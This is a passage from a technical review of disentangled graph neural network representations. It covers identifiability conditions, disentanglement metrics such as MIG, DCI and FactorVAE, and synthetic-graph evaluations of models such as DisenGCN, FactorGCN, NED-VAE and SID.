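| No tie, weak tie, strong tie | 2 | up to 2 |
| No bond, or a single, double, triple or aromatic bond | 4 | up to 4 |
| Message counts with mean exp(s·s′) | no limit | 1 |

The condition is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. Suppose the decoder makes a yes-or-no edge less likely as the sum of (sᵢ − s′ᵢ)⁴ grows. If Anna and Ben differ by 1 in both factors, the sum is 2. After a 45-degree rotation, they differ by about 1.41 in one factor and 0 in the other, and the sum is 4. The rotation changes the edge probability, so a designer who knows the exact form of the decoder can use the data to rule out the rotation, even with K = 1.

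Sasaki tested the theory with a method called graph component analysis. One network estimates s from each node's features, and the model learns to distinguish real link weights from the same weights shuffled among the pairs. The simulated graphs had 10,000 nodes, with either independent Laplace factors or correlated Gaussian ones. With six features per node and K = 10, the estimates correlated very highly with the true factors when there were six or fewer factors. Accuracy fell quickly beyond that, as expected, because six features can't invertibly encode more than six factors. In a second experiment with six factors and six features, the correlations were low for K below 6 and rose sharply at K = 6.

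The second experiment matches the theory well, but its link weights were more informative than most real ones. In the simulation, agreement in factor k mainly raised the probability of weight k, so weight 3, for example, was close to a label for "these two people match in factor 3". A weight that measures overall friendship strength would be a harder test.

Few of the graphs used to evaluate disentangled GNNs come close to meeting the condition. Citation networks have K = 1, because a paper either cites another or doesn't, and most graph datasets record no edge attributes. The dimension counts individual numbers rather than channels, so eight channels of eight numbers would need K = 64 if every number had to be recoverable. Recovering each channel only as a block might work with a smaller K, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

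### Neighbours' features as the extra measurement

The people around Anna can supply the auxiliary information instead. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Estimation under Networked Interference without Networked Unconfoundedness Assumption*, study treatments that affect more than the person who receives them, such as a flu vaccination that also protects the recipient's contacts. Hidden causes such as income may influence both who gets vaccinated and who falls ill, which would bias a simple comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

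In their model, Anna's observed features are a noisy function of her hidden causes, and her neighbours' features are the auxiliary variable. Given those features, the hidden causes follow an exponential-family distribution, a broad class that includes the Gaussian and allows the causes to depend on each other. If the function is invertible and the neighbours' features shift this distribution in enough different ways, the data determine the hidden causes except for their order and an invertible transformation of each one.

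"Enough" means at least k + 1 different neighbour profiles whose effects on the distribution's statistics are linearly independent, where k is the number of those statistics, with at least two for each cause. Three hidden causes therefore need at least seven suitable profiles. Chen, Cai and colleagues consider the condition mild when the features are rich, but it fails even then if the features carry no information about one of the causes. For example, if the profiles of Anna's contacts don't help to predict her hobbies, the hobby statistics never shift.

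The model also requires the neighbours' features to be related to Anna's only through her hidden causes. This excludes direct imitation, such as listing an interest on a profile because a friend has listed it. Social networks probably violate this requirement often.

A second theorem shows that the recovered causes can be sorted by whether they affect only Anna's outcome, only her neighbours' outcomes, or both. The outcome model has separate slots for these three groups, and fitting it to the observed outcomes puts each cause in the right group. This seems to require the right number of slots. If the group for "both" had a spare slot, a cause that affects only Anna could go there with zero influence on her neighbours, and the model would fit the outcomes equally well. Causes within a group, such as work and family if each affects both Anna and her neighbours, can be separated only through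 the first theorem.

The main experiments used two social networks, BlogCatalog and Flickr, with simulated treatments and outcomes. The researchers treated the original node features as the hidden causes and gave the model only noisy weighted sums of them. Their method, CaLaNet, estimated the treatment effects more accurately than all eight competing methods. This accuracy is good evidence that the model captured the relevant information but weak evidence that it separated the causes, because adjusting for an invertible mixture of the causes removes the same bias as adjusting for the causes themselves.

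### One experiment per factor

An experiment that changes one hidden factor and leaves the others' mechanisms alone provides stronger information. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) works out how many such interventions are needed to recover the factors in a linear model. In this model, the factors may influence one another through a causal graph without cycles, and each observed variable is a weighted sum of the factors. A perfect intervention on a factor removes the influence of its causes, though the factor can still vary at random. A soft intervention changes how the factor responds to its causes and may leave their influence in place.

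With d factors, data from the undisturbed system and from one perfect intervention on each factor determine the causal graph, the mixing weights and which factor each intervention changed, so the targets need not be known in advance. Only the numbering of the factors remains undetermined, because the model fixes their scale by convention. If one factor has no intervention, some models cannot be distinguished, so in the worst case all d interventions are necessary.

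The paper's two-factor example shows what goes wrong. Call the factors work ties z₂ and family ties z₁, and suppose that work crowds out family, so that z₁ = −z₂ + noise. Both noise terms have variance 1, and the observed variables are

x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂, x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂.

An intervention then lowers the variance of work ties to ¼. In a rival account, work and family are independent, with x₁ = −2z₁ + 4z₂ and x₂ = 2z₁ − 3z₂. Both accounts give variances of 20 and 13 and a covariance of −16 before the intervention, and 8, 6.25 and −7 after it, so no amount of such data can show whether work affects family. A perfect intervention on family ties would distinguish the accounts. In the first, it would remove the influence of work on family and reduce the contribution of work to x₁ from 4z₂ to 2z₂, while in the second that contribution would stay at 4z₂.

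The recovery method compares the inverse covariance matrix after each intervention with the one from the undisturbed system. The difference has rank 1 if the changed factor has no causes among the other factors, and rank 2 otherwise. The method first finds the factors without causes, removes the directions they explain, and repeats the search on what is left. This reveals the causal order, and the perfect interventions then determine the weights.

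Squires and colleagues tested it on 500 random models at each sample size, with five factors and ten observed variables. Errors shrank steadily as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They also built a more realistic simulation from data on 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations of one gene. Its effects were smaller, so they used 1 million to 100 million samples, and the method recovered the model. So an experiment can meet the assumptions of a guarantee for unlimited data and still have far too few samples to benefit from it.

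### Soft interventions leave the factor values mixed

Many real experiments change a factor's mechanism without cutting the factor off from its causes. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to these soft interventions and allows the observations to be polynomial functions of the factors. The guarantees again require at least one intervention on every factor.

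The researchers also need a condition that prevents effects from cancelling. Suppose hobby ties equal work ties plus noise. One experiment adds 1 to everyone's work ties, which raises hobby ties too, and another adds 1 to hobby ties alone. The difference "hobby minus work" changes only in the second experiment, so a model could treat it as a cause of hobby ties and reverse the arrow between the two targets. The condition, linear interventional faithfulness, rules this out by requiring an intervention's effect to persist in certain weighted sums of the factors. The researchers prove that a large class of nonlinear models satisfies it.

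Under these assumptions, the data are enough to determine which interventions share a target and which targets are upstream of others. With a further assumption about conditional independence, they also determine the direct causal links. The values of the factors are still ambiguous. If work affects hobbies, a model can replace "hobby" with "hobby plus work" and keep the same causal graph and targets, because a soft intervention may leave the influence of work in place. A perfect intervention on hobbies would rule out this substitution, because it removes the influence of work on hobbies, while "hobby plus work" would still depend on work.

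The theorem therefore identifies a causal graph over the factors but does not guarantee a disentangled representation in the sense used here. A channel called "hobby" could also contain any multiple of the work factor. This mixing does not affect predictions for unseen combinations of interventions, so the theory still guarantees that they are correct. Correct predictions therefore cannot show whether each channel contains only one factor.

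### A graph that helps without identifying

*Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (Zhang, Li and Zheleva, 2025) introduces GraCE-VAE, which adds a GNN to this approach. The data come from experiments that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter the activity of chosen genes in individual cells. The nodes are genes and biological pathways, and the edges record known relations, such as proteins that bind to each other.

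The encoder passes messages through this network and estimates the random noise behind each latent factor. The decoder feeds the noise through a learned causal graph to obtain the factors, then computes the activity of every gene from the factors alone. Another network assigns each experiment to one factor and sets the size of the shift in that factor. The model is trained to reproduce the undisturbed cells and to generate cells that resemble those from each experiment.

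Zhang, Li and Zheleva take their guarantee from the theorem on soft interventions. It holds only if gene activity does not depend on the network once the latent factors are known, which they assume. The network can make the factors easier to estimate, but the interventions identify them. The paper's appendix overstates the guarantee by describing the remaining ambiguity as only a reordering, rescaling and shifting of the factors. The theorem doesn't rule out adding one factor to another.

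The guarantee also assumes that the samples from each experiment are independent. This is reasonable for cells that share one fixed network of genes. But in a social network, each person is a node and people influence their neighbours, so the samples depend on one another. Zhang, Li and Zheleva leave such data for future work.

The largest set of comparisons used 8,907 undisturbed and 99,590 altered cells, with 105 target genes. The models were trained on changes to single genes and then predicted the effects of changing two at once. The table gives the R² for the genes that responded most, averaged over ten runs. A perfect score is 1.

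| Model | Single genes | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, no network | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Causal decoder, pathways as plain inputs | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GraCE-VAE | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| GraCE-VAE, half the edges random | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GraCE-VAE, only edges between genes | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| GNN encoder, ordinary decoder | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Biological knowledge helped with unseen pairs, but the exact edges hardly mattered. A plain list of active pathways did as well as the GNN, and randomizing half the edges lowered the score by 0.005, well within the variation between runs. Replacing the causal decoder with an ordinary one lowered it much more. This fits the theory, in which the interventions and the causal model make the factors recoverable.

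Nobody knows the true latent factors in these cells, and Zhang, Li and Zheleva don't claim to have recovered the true causal graph. They interpret 11 groups of genes, including one for the cell cycle and one for interferon signalling. Zhang, Squires and colleagues had found seven groups in the same data. The number of factors should be the same with unlimited data and correct assumptions. The two studies used different procedures to choose that number, so the mismatch doesn't refute either model, but it is a reason to be cautious about the individual groups.

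Genetic screens come closest to meeting the requirements because biologists can target one gene at a time, although a single gene may affect several latent factors. The requirements are much harder to meet for social networks. An employer can change work ties by transferring staff at random, but no experiment can reassign people's relatives. Natural events such as a factory closure also tend to alter several kinds of tie at once.

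### Nodes that belong to one factor

A third approach needs neither extra measurements nor experiments. DiGGR, the model from *Disentangled Generative Graph Representation Learning*, restricts the factors themselves. Each node u has a non-negative affiliation z(u,k) with each factor k. Two nodes interact a random number of times, with a Poisson distribution whose mean is

Σ γ_k z(u,k) z(v,k), summed over the factors k,

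where γ_k is the overall activity of factor k. An edge appears if they interact at least once. For example, if γ_k is 1 and Anna and Ben have work affiliations of 1.5 and 1 and share no other factor, the mean is 1.5 and the probability of an edge is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 0.78.

A GNN estimates the affiliations from the graph and the node features. DiGGR then gives each factor its own weighted copy of the edges by applying a softmax to the terms γ_k z(u,k) z(v,k). With four factors, the edge between Anna and Ben gets a weight of 0.60 for work and 0.13 for each of the others. Under the model's assumptions about how edges arise, only work could have produced this edge, yet the other factors get 40% of its weight. For the step that hides node features, DiGGR also assigns each node to a single factor, because softer assignments produced groups that overlapped too much.

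The guarantee comes from non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes a table of non-negative numbers as a product of two smaller non-negative tables. Non-negativity excludes many rotations, including the earlier 45-degree rotation that took Anna from (2, 0) to (1.41, −1.41), but it can still allow small ones when everyone has some of both factors. For example, if Anna has (2, 1) and Ben has (1, 2), a 10-degree rotation gives (2.14, 0.64) and (1.33, 1.80). All four numbers are still positive, and the dot product is still 4.

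DiGGR's argument therefore requires nodes at the edge of the allowed region. For a given factor, at least one node must belong only to that factor, and at least r − 1 nodes must have no affiliation with it, where r is the rank of the table of interactions. The guarantee is only partial. For example, a newcomer who knows only colleagues can help identify the work factor, but can't help separate family from hobbies.

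The first condition is plausible in large graphs, and topic models make a similar assumption about words that occur in only one topic. But the trained model satisfies the conditions only approximately. Its prior for affiliations is a Gamma distribution with shape 1, which favours small values but never gives an exact zero. Only about 10% of draws fall below a tenth of the average. The argument also replaces random affiliations with their averages and treats the number of interactions as known, although the data record only whether an edge exists.

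The tests give modest support for separate factors. SEPIN measures how much information each dimension carries that the others don't. On Cora, DiGGR scored 0.00294 for the ten best dimensions, and GraphMAE, a similar model without factors, scored 0.00258. On a scale where 1 means that the groups of nodes for different factors coincide, DiGGR's overlap was 0.24 and 0.35 on two of seven datasets but between 0.76 and 0.95 on the other five. A simpler way of learning the factors gave nearly complete overlap on most datasets but did better than DiGGR on NCI1 and PROTEINS. So on most of these graphs, DiGGR's factors barely differ from one another, which is the weakest claim that could be made about them.

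### Causal models without interventions

A causal graph inside a model doesn't identify the factors by itself. Zhang, Squires and colleagues show that if the observations are polynomial functions of the factors, undisturbed data determine only the number of factors and the factors up to an invertible linear mixture. Any causal graph over the factors can explain such data. For linear models, Squires and colleagues show that one possible explanation always has completely independent factors. If a model trained on undisturbed data draws an arrow from work to family, the arrow must come from a further assumption, such as a preference for few links. Even the guarantee of recovery up to a linear mixture doesn't carry over directly to ordinary graphs, because an edge that is either present or absent is not a polynomial function of continuous factors.

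Some models assume the missing information. Feng, Zhang and Yang proposed a concept-free causal version of the variational graph autoencoder in 2023. As Zhang, Li and Zheleva describe it, the method takes at least part of the causal graph as given and predicts the remaining links. This can help when scientists already know much of the causal structure, but it doesn't help with a friendship network in which the hidden causes and the relations between them are both unknown.

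The 2026 work on multiplex graphs discussed earlier proves that its method separates shared from layer-specific information, but the proof depends on the recorded layers and the minimality assumption, not on the causal language. If the shared part contains both a person's profession and their family background, the theorem does not guarantee that the two end up in separate channels.

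## Tests on synthetic graphs whose factors are known

Researchers who generate their own graphs know every factor that produced them, so they can compare a model's latent factors with the true ones. Five studies published between 2019 and 2024 tested disentangled graph models on such data. The studies of FactorGCN, NED-VAE and SID made this comparison. The studies of DisenGCN and DVGA instead measured how well the models predict labels or missing edges, which a model can do well without separating the factors.

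### What the scores measure

The mutual information gap (MIG) checks whether a single coordinate of the code holds the information about each factor. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about one quantity that another quantity removes. Suppose half of all people have relatives in the network, so "has relatives here" carries 1 bit of uncertainty. If c₁ removes 0.9 bits of it, c₂ removes 0.2 bits and the other coordinates remove less, the gap is 0.7. In general,

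MIG = average over the factors k of [I(best coordinate; z_k) − I(second best; z_k)] / H(z_k),

where I is mutual information and H(z_k) is the total uncertainty about factor k.

The DCI disentanglement score rates each coordinate instead of each factor. Decision trees learn to predict each factor from the code, and their reliance on each coordinate gives the importance shares described in the first section. If c₁ has a share of 0.9 for family and 0.1 for work, the entropy of the shares is 0.47, so c₁ scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The final score is the average over all coordinates, weighted by their importance to the predictions.

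The FactorVAE score requires control over how the data are generated. The tester fixes one factor, such as work ties, at a random value and generates 64 samples in which the other factors vary. One coordinate of the code will vary least, relative to its usual variation. A simple classifier then uses the index of that coordinate to guess which factor the tester fixed. If c₁ varies least whenever work is fixed and c₂ whenever family is fixed, the classifier is always right and the score is 100%. Random guessing gives 50% with two factors and 33% with three.

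These scores can disagree completely about the same code:

| Code for two independent factors | MIG | DCI | FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor in each coordinate | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Both factors in c₁, nothing in c₂ | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Work in both c₁ and c₂, family in c₃ | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Gaussian factors rotated by 30 degrees | about 0.18 | about 0.19 | 100% |
| Gaussian factors rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 50% |

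The second row is possible with yes-or-no factors, because c₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ takes a different value for each of the four combinations. MIG is perfect because no other coordinate carries information about either factor, but c₁ encodes both factors at once. In the fourth row, c₁ is 0.87z₁ + 0.5z₂ and c₂ is 0.87z₂ − 0.5z₁. Fixing z₁ leaves c₁ with a quarter of its variance and c₂ with three quarters, and fixing z₂ does the reverse, so the classifier always identifies the fixed factor. A code can therefore have a FactorVAE score of 100% even when a quarter of each coordinate's variance comes from the wrong factor.

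Metrics also disagree about trained models. *From Core to Detail* (2026) tested a new image model on rendered scenes and found that it spread each colour over two coordinates. The model scored below three VAEs on MIG, which penalises such spreading, but one version had the highest DCI score of all.

FactorGCN produces weighted edges, so Yang and colleagues devised two scores for graphs. One of them, the edge edit distance, counts the edges one must add or remove to turn a factor graph into a planted graph. Suppose the planted graph has three edges, A–B, B–C and C–D. The tester keeps only the three heaviest edges of the factor graph to match that number. If those edges are A–B, B–C and A–D, the distance is 2, because matching the planted graph requires removing A–D and adding C–D.

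With several graphs, the tester also has to pair each factor graph with a planted graph. Suppose factor graph 1 is at distance 2 from planted graph 1 and 6 from planted graph 2, and factor graph 2 is at distances 5 and 3. Pairing them in order gives a total distance of 2 + 3 = 5, while the reverse pairing gives 6 + 5 = 11, so the tester pairs them in order.

The tester repeats this matching for every sample, so the distance can be low even if factor graph 1 doesn't match the same planted graph each time. The C-Score measures how consistent the matches are. For each planted graph, the tester finds the share of samples in which it matches its most frequent factor graph, and the C-Score is the average of these shares. If a planted house matches factor graph 1 in six samples out of ten, factor graph 2 in three and factor graph 3 in one, its share is 0.6. A perfect score is 1. With four factor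 graphs, the lowest possible score is 0.25, because the most frequent of four matches must occur at least a quarter of the time.

### Overlaid communities

To test DisenGCN, Ma and colleagues generated K random graphs on the same 1,000 nodes. Each graph divides the nodes into 16 communities and links nodes mainly within them. They then added the K graphs together into a single graph that does not record which graph each edge came from. Every node belongs to one community in each of the K graphs, so it has K correct labels out of 16K. The network has to predict these labels, with each node's list of neighbors as its only node features.

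The measure is micro-F1, which combines precision and recall over all labels. If a network predicts four communities for Anna and three are among her four true ones, precision, recall and F1 are all 75%. The comparison includes the plain GCN and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Planted graphs | GCN | GAT | DisenGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 |
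| 6 | 65.7 | 60.9 | 74.7 |
| 8 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 54.6 |
| 10 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 44.0 |
| 12 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 28.2 |
| 14 | 18.1 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
| 16 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 22.0 |

DisenGCN outperforms the other two networks in every test. Its relative advantage over the better of the two is largest, at 17.6%, with ten planted graphs. All three networks get worse as the number of planted graphs rises, partly because Ma and colleagues kept the average number of neighbours at about 40. With four planted graphs, a node has about ten neighbours from each, but with 16 it has only two or three from each, which is little evidence for choosing among 16 communities.

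These results show that DisenGCN is a better classifier for graphs of this kind, but not that its channels match the planted graphs. The last layer combines all the channels, so it can predict the labels even if each channel mixes several of those graphs. The GCN, which has no channels, still reaches 78.8%.

Each label belongs to a known planted graph, so a direct test would have been easy. One could train a small classifier on a single channel and check whether it predicts the communities of one planted graph but not those of the others. Ma and colleagues report no such test. Their correlation plot with eight clear blocks, described in the first section, shows that the channels differ from one another. They set the number of channels to the true number of factors for that plot, but tuned it for the table.

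Another experiment provides indirect evidence that the channels match the planted graphs. With eight planted graphs and a single layer, label prediction was best with around eight channels. If the channels were unrelated to the planted graphs, there would be no obvious reason for prediction to be best at that number. But the channels share a vector of about 64 numbers, so adding channels leaves fewer numbers for each, and the best compromise might fall near eight for that reason. Repeating the experiment with four and twelve planted graphs would show whether the best number of channels changes with the number of planted graphs.

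The ceiling on the routing probabilities also limited how good the match could be. At the temperature of 1 that Ma and colleagues used, even a network that had found all eight planted graphs couldn't have separated their edges cleanly.

Guo and colleagues, who designed LGD-GCN, later trained DisenGCN on synthetic graphs of varying density. Its F1 was 84.1% on the densest graph and 38.4% on the sparsest. This test also measures label prediction, but it suggests that DisenGCN's success depends on each node having many neighbours. Citation networks such as Cora are far sparser than the graphs in Ma and colleagues' test.

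Fan and Gao used the same construction in 2024 to test DVGA and DGA, with four to ten planted graphs. Their models are trained to predict missing edges and receive no community labels, so the training does not specify the factors. The table gives the AUC in per cent, where random guessing scores 50.

| Planted graphs | Plain autoencoder | DGA | Plain variational autoencoder | DVGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
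| 4 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 74.8 | 79.6 |
| 6 | 67.7 | 79.8 | 58.4 | 68.3 |
| 8 | 63.9 | 79.7 | 55.9 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 59.8 | 76.1 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

The advantage grows with the number of factors, as expected if separate channels help. However, Fan and Gao ran 100 trials to tune their own models for each configuration, but took most of the plain autoencoders' settings from earlier papers that used citation networks. Some of the gap may therefore come from tuning. Ma and colleagues tuned DisenGCN and its competitors with the same procedure, which is fairer.

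The decoder of DGA and DVGA could also explain part of the gap, because it gives extra weight to the best-matching channel, and in these graphs sharing a single community is enough to make an edge likely. Fan and Gao show four blocks in the correlations of a DVGA trained on four planted graphs, but they don't report which planted graph, if any, each block represents. A match found without labels would have been stronger evidence than one found with them.

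### Merged templates

Yang and colleagues compared learned factors with the known factors of synthetic graphs. They used a fixed set of small template graphs, such as a balanced tree, a variant of the house graph and a Turán graph (nodes split into groups, with edges only between groups). For each sample, they chose half of the templates, added isolated nodes to each until it had 15 nodes, and merged them into a single graph. FactorGCN should then put each template's edges into a separate factor graph.

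The training labels show which templates are present in each sample. With four templates, the label (1, 0, 1, 0) means that a sample contains the first and the third. The network is not given which edges came from which template, but the labels identify the factors it has to find. An unlabelled friendship network lacks this information, so this test is easier than the task the method is meant for.

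The main results are for four templates, averaged over five runs. GAT computes several sets of edge weights at once, and Yang and colleagues treated these as its factor graphs. The MLP has no message passing, but it still has access to the edges because the node features are rows of the table of connections.

| Model | Micro-F1 | Edit distance (lower is better) | C-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.940 | – | – |
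| GCN | 0.947 | – | – |
| GAT | 0.923 | 12.59 | 0.288 |
| GAT with FactorGCN's discriminator | 0.928 | 12.35 | 0.274 |
| DisenGCN | 0.904 | 10.54 | 0.367 |
| FactorGCN | 0.995 | 10.59 | 0.532 |
| Random factor graphs | 0.250 | 32.09 | 0.315 |

FactorGCN's C-Score is the best direct evidence that an edge-sorting network can find planted relations. It is 0.165 higher than DisenGCN's, a gap several times the variation between runs. But the score is 0.532, about a third of the way from the random score of 0.315 to perfect consistency. A template matches its usual factor graph in only about half of the samples, so even if factor graph 2 usually shows the tree, it often won't in a new sample.

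FactorGCN and DisenGCN recover the templates about equally well within a single sample. Their edit distances are effectively tied, since both vary by more than 4. But FactorGCN more often assigns a template to the same factor graph across samples. Its discriminator may explain this, because it rewards factor graphs that can be recognised by number. The discriminator is not enough by itself, though. Adding it to GAT left both scores almost unchanged, and GAT's C-Score is below that of random factor graphs with or without it.

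The table also shows that label prediction is a poor guide to how well a network recovers the factors. DisenGCN has the lowest micro-F1 of any trained network but the second-highest C-Score. GAT and the GCN both predict labels better than DisenGCN, but GAT recovers the templates less well and the GCN produces no factor graphs.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of templates from two to six, but they compared the models only on label prediction. With two templates, FactorGCN, GCN and MLP all predict the labels perfectly. With six, FactorGCN scores 0.813 and the MLP 0.809, a negligible difference given that FactorGCN's score varies by 0.049 between runs. The clear advantage at four templates doesn't extend to six. In a separate experiment, the results were best with slightly more factor graphs than there were true ones, but using this finding to choose the number of factor graphs requires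 knowing the true number.

### Planted generator settings

NED-VAE and SID encode whole graphs, and the known factors in their tests are the settings of a random-graph generator. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of nodes has the same probability of an edge. A Watts–Strogatz graph starts as a ring in which each node has edges to its k nearest neighbours, and the generator then moves one end of each edge to a random node with probability p.

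For NED-VAE, Guo and colleagues (not the LGD-GCN group) generated 37,500 graphs of each type with three factors. In the Erdős–Rényi graphs, factor a is the probability of an edge and b is the average of a node attribute. The third, c, sets a second attribute equal to the node's number of edges plus 10c, so a node with seven edges has the value 37 when c is 3. They call c a joint factor, but it has no effect on the edges of these graphs. It is joint only in that one needs the edges to work out c exactly from a node's second attribute. The Watts–Strogatz graphs are a better test of a joint cause, because c also sets the probability of moving an edge.

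On the Erdős–Rényi graphs, NED-VAE outperformed GraphVAE, an earlier autoencoder for whole graphs. The FactorVAE score rose from 33%, the level of random guessing, to 87%, and DCI rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The best variant reached 99% on the FactorVAE score and 0.73 on DCI. The Watts–Strogatz results are much less consistent. Modularity, in the last column of the table, is high when each coordinate contains information about only one factor.

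| Model | FactorVAE | DCI | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphVAE | 37.9% | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| GDVAE, with one encoder for everything | 37.9% | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| NED-VAE | 65.0% | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| NED-IPVAE-II | 97.8% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| NED-VTCVAE | 49.3% | 0.17 | 0.51 |

NED-IPVAE-II has a FactorVAE score of 97.8%, which Guo and colleagues emphasise as an improvement of about 60 points. However, its DCI score is barely better than GraphVAE's, and its modularity score is worse than that of GDVAE, the baseline that does not try to separate the three kinds of factor. Partly mixed factors would explain this result, since the 30-degree rotation in the earlier table has almost the same FactorVAE and DCI scores (100% and 0.19). Their paper reports no variation between runs, so it is also unclear whether differences such as 0.16 against 0.17 are meaningful.

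NED-VAE's design fits this test unusually well because the data have one factor for nodes, one for edges and one for both, and the model has a separate code for each type. Guo and colleagues also tested it on simulations of a folding protein with two known factors, the time elapsed and the concentration of ions. Both affect only the edges, so giving each type its own code can't separate them. NED-VAE's FactorVAE score there was 62%, where guessing gives 50%, and its DCI was 0.31, compared with 0.20 for GraphVAE. This improvement is much smaller than the one on the Erdős–Rényi graphs.

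In 2022, Mercatali and colleagues trained each model with ten random seeds and measured the scores, which are out of 100, on 1,000 graphs. They also used the encoders of DisenGCN and FactorGCN inside autoencoders, which makes this a useful independent test of those two designs.

| Encoder | MIG, Watts–Strogatz | DCI, Watts–Strogatz | MIG, Erdős–Rényi | DCI, Erdős–Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 23.2 | 43.8 | 22.5 | 54.1 |
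| GAT | 17.4 | 53.2 | 31.4 | 54.0 |
| FactorGCN | 26.4 | 53.4 | 35.1 | 53.8 |
| DisenGCN | 27.1 | 52.2 | 41.3 | 53.5 |
| SID, unconditional | 28.5 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| SID, conditional | 49.1 | 59.7 | 52.4 | 60.5 |

The conditional version of SID has the highest MIG on the Watts–Strogatz graphs by about 20 points. That gap is many times the variation between seeds, so it's unlikely to be luck. On the Erdős–Rényi graphs, both versions of SID score about the same, well ahead of the others.

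DisenGCN and FactorGCN do much worse. On the Watts–Strogatz graphs, their MIG is only three or four points above that of a plain GCN. On the Erdős–Rényi graphs, DisenGCN's MIG is nearly twice the GCN's, but its DCI is slightly lower. MIG compares the best coordinate for each factor with the second best, so DisenGCN's encoder may be concentrating each factor in fewer coordinates without making each coordinate more specific to one factor. The comparison is a little unfair to both models, since they were designed to sort a node's neighbours or edges, not to estimate a generator's settings.

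Mercatali and colleagues also tried to work out what SID's latent variables represent by changing them in a trained conditional model and inspecting the generated graphs. They list three factors for the Watts–Strogatz generator: the number of nodes n, the number of nearest neighbours k and the rewiring probability p. The three latent variables they describe control a node attribute, the number of edges and the number of nodes, so only the number of nodes clearly appears in both lists.

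The number of edges, which Mercatali and colleagues call connectivity, isn't a good substitute for p. Rewiring moves edges without adding or removing any, so a graph with 20 nodes and k = 4 has 40 edges whatever the value of p. The latent variable for connectivity is therefore more likely to track k, which leaves no latent variable for p, and the node attribute isn't among the listed factors. As a result, the high MIG and the generated graphs support each other less than they seem to. Mercatali and colleagues leave a proof of identifiability to future work, so theory doesn't settle whether the latent variables match the real factors either.

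### Seeds, settings and baselines

Locatello and colleagues' experiments on images show how much a small comparison can mislead. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six VAE methods, six strengths of each method's penalty, 50 random seeds and seven datasets with known factors. All had the same architecture, so differences in score could come only from the method, the penalty strength or the seed.

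No method was consistently the best. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed, which determines random details such as the initial weights. A run with a good seed and a bad strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good strength.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise the good models without knowing the factors. Reconstruction error and the other quantities available without labels had no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. When they chose the best settings on one dataset and used them on another, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 59% of the time if the score stayed the same. If the score changed too, the figure fell to 55%, close to chance. Settings tuned on synthetic graphs may therefore be of little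 help on a real network whose factors are unknown.

They also found that independence penalties of the kind used in models such as NED-VAE usually made the encoder's noisy samples less dependent. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and with most methods the means became more dependent as the penalty grew. Noise in the samples can hide dependence between the means. For example, if two coordinates have identical means with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the means have a correlation of 1 but the samples have a correlation of only about 0.01.

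Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets. They found that the scores differ systematically, both because they define disentanglement differently and because they use different methods to estimate the relation between factors and coordinates. So contradictory results like those for NED-VAE and for DisenGCN's encoder also occur outside graphs.

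The graph studies are far smaller, and their precautions vary:

| Model tested | Variation between runs | Number of latent factors | Plain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisenGCN (2019) | Reported | Tuned for the table, set to the truth for the plot | GCN and GAT, tuned the same way |
| FactorGCN (2020) | Five runs | Best slightly above the true number | GCN and MLP, for labels only |
| NED-VAE (2020) | Not reported | A code for each planted type | Autoencoders without separate codes |
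| SID (2022) | Ten seeds | Same settings for both kinds of graph | GCN and GAT autoencoders |
| DVGA (2024) | Five runs | Tuned for link prediction | Autoencoders with mostly published settings |

When the graph studies report variation, it is usually small compared with the differences they emphasise. The MIG scores in Mercatali and colleagues' table vary by 1 to 3 points between seeds. The graph results look more stable than those for images, perhaps because the synthetic graphs are simpler or because some of the networks learn from labels. But the ten seeds were all run at one setting, and the disentanglement scores changed noticeably when Mercatali and colleagues varied SID's penalties and the size of its matrices. Computing those scores requires the true factors, so nobody could use the scores to choose settings for an unlabelled graph.

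The baselines could also be more informative. A plain GCN has no factor graphs, so Yang and colleagues couldn't give it a C-Score, and the random factor graphs they used instead are easy to beat on edit distance. A better baseline would be a trained plain GCN, with edges grouped by the similarity of their endpoints' vectors and each group scored as a factor graph. If these groups matched the templates as well as FactorGCN's factor graphs do, that would suggest its special architecture doesn't improve the match.

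### Tests from 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these five tests. Recent papers have introduced new synthetic graphs instead, which makes their results hard to compare with the older ones.

*DRGW* (2026) presents a way of hiding an identifying mark in a graph, using one part of the representation for the graph's structure and another for the mark. The paper tests the method on 2,000 generated graphs of 100 nodes each, which vary in how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. The structural part predicted this property well and scored high on MIG and DCI, while the part for the mark scored close to zero. This is good evidence that the part for the mark contains little information about that property. But the test has only one planted factor, so the high DCI score does not show whether the structural part would keep two factors apart.

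*Causality-Driven Disentangled Representation Learning in Multiplex Graphs* divides learned representations into shared and layer-specific parts and tests this division on several synthetic datasets. It trains classifiers on the representations and plots the two parts for graphs with three and six classes. These tests check what information each part contains, but not whether the causes within a part have separate coordinates.

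## Tests on real graphs

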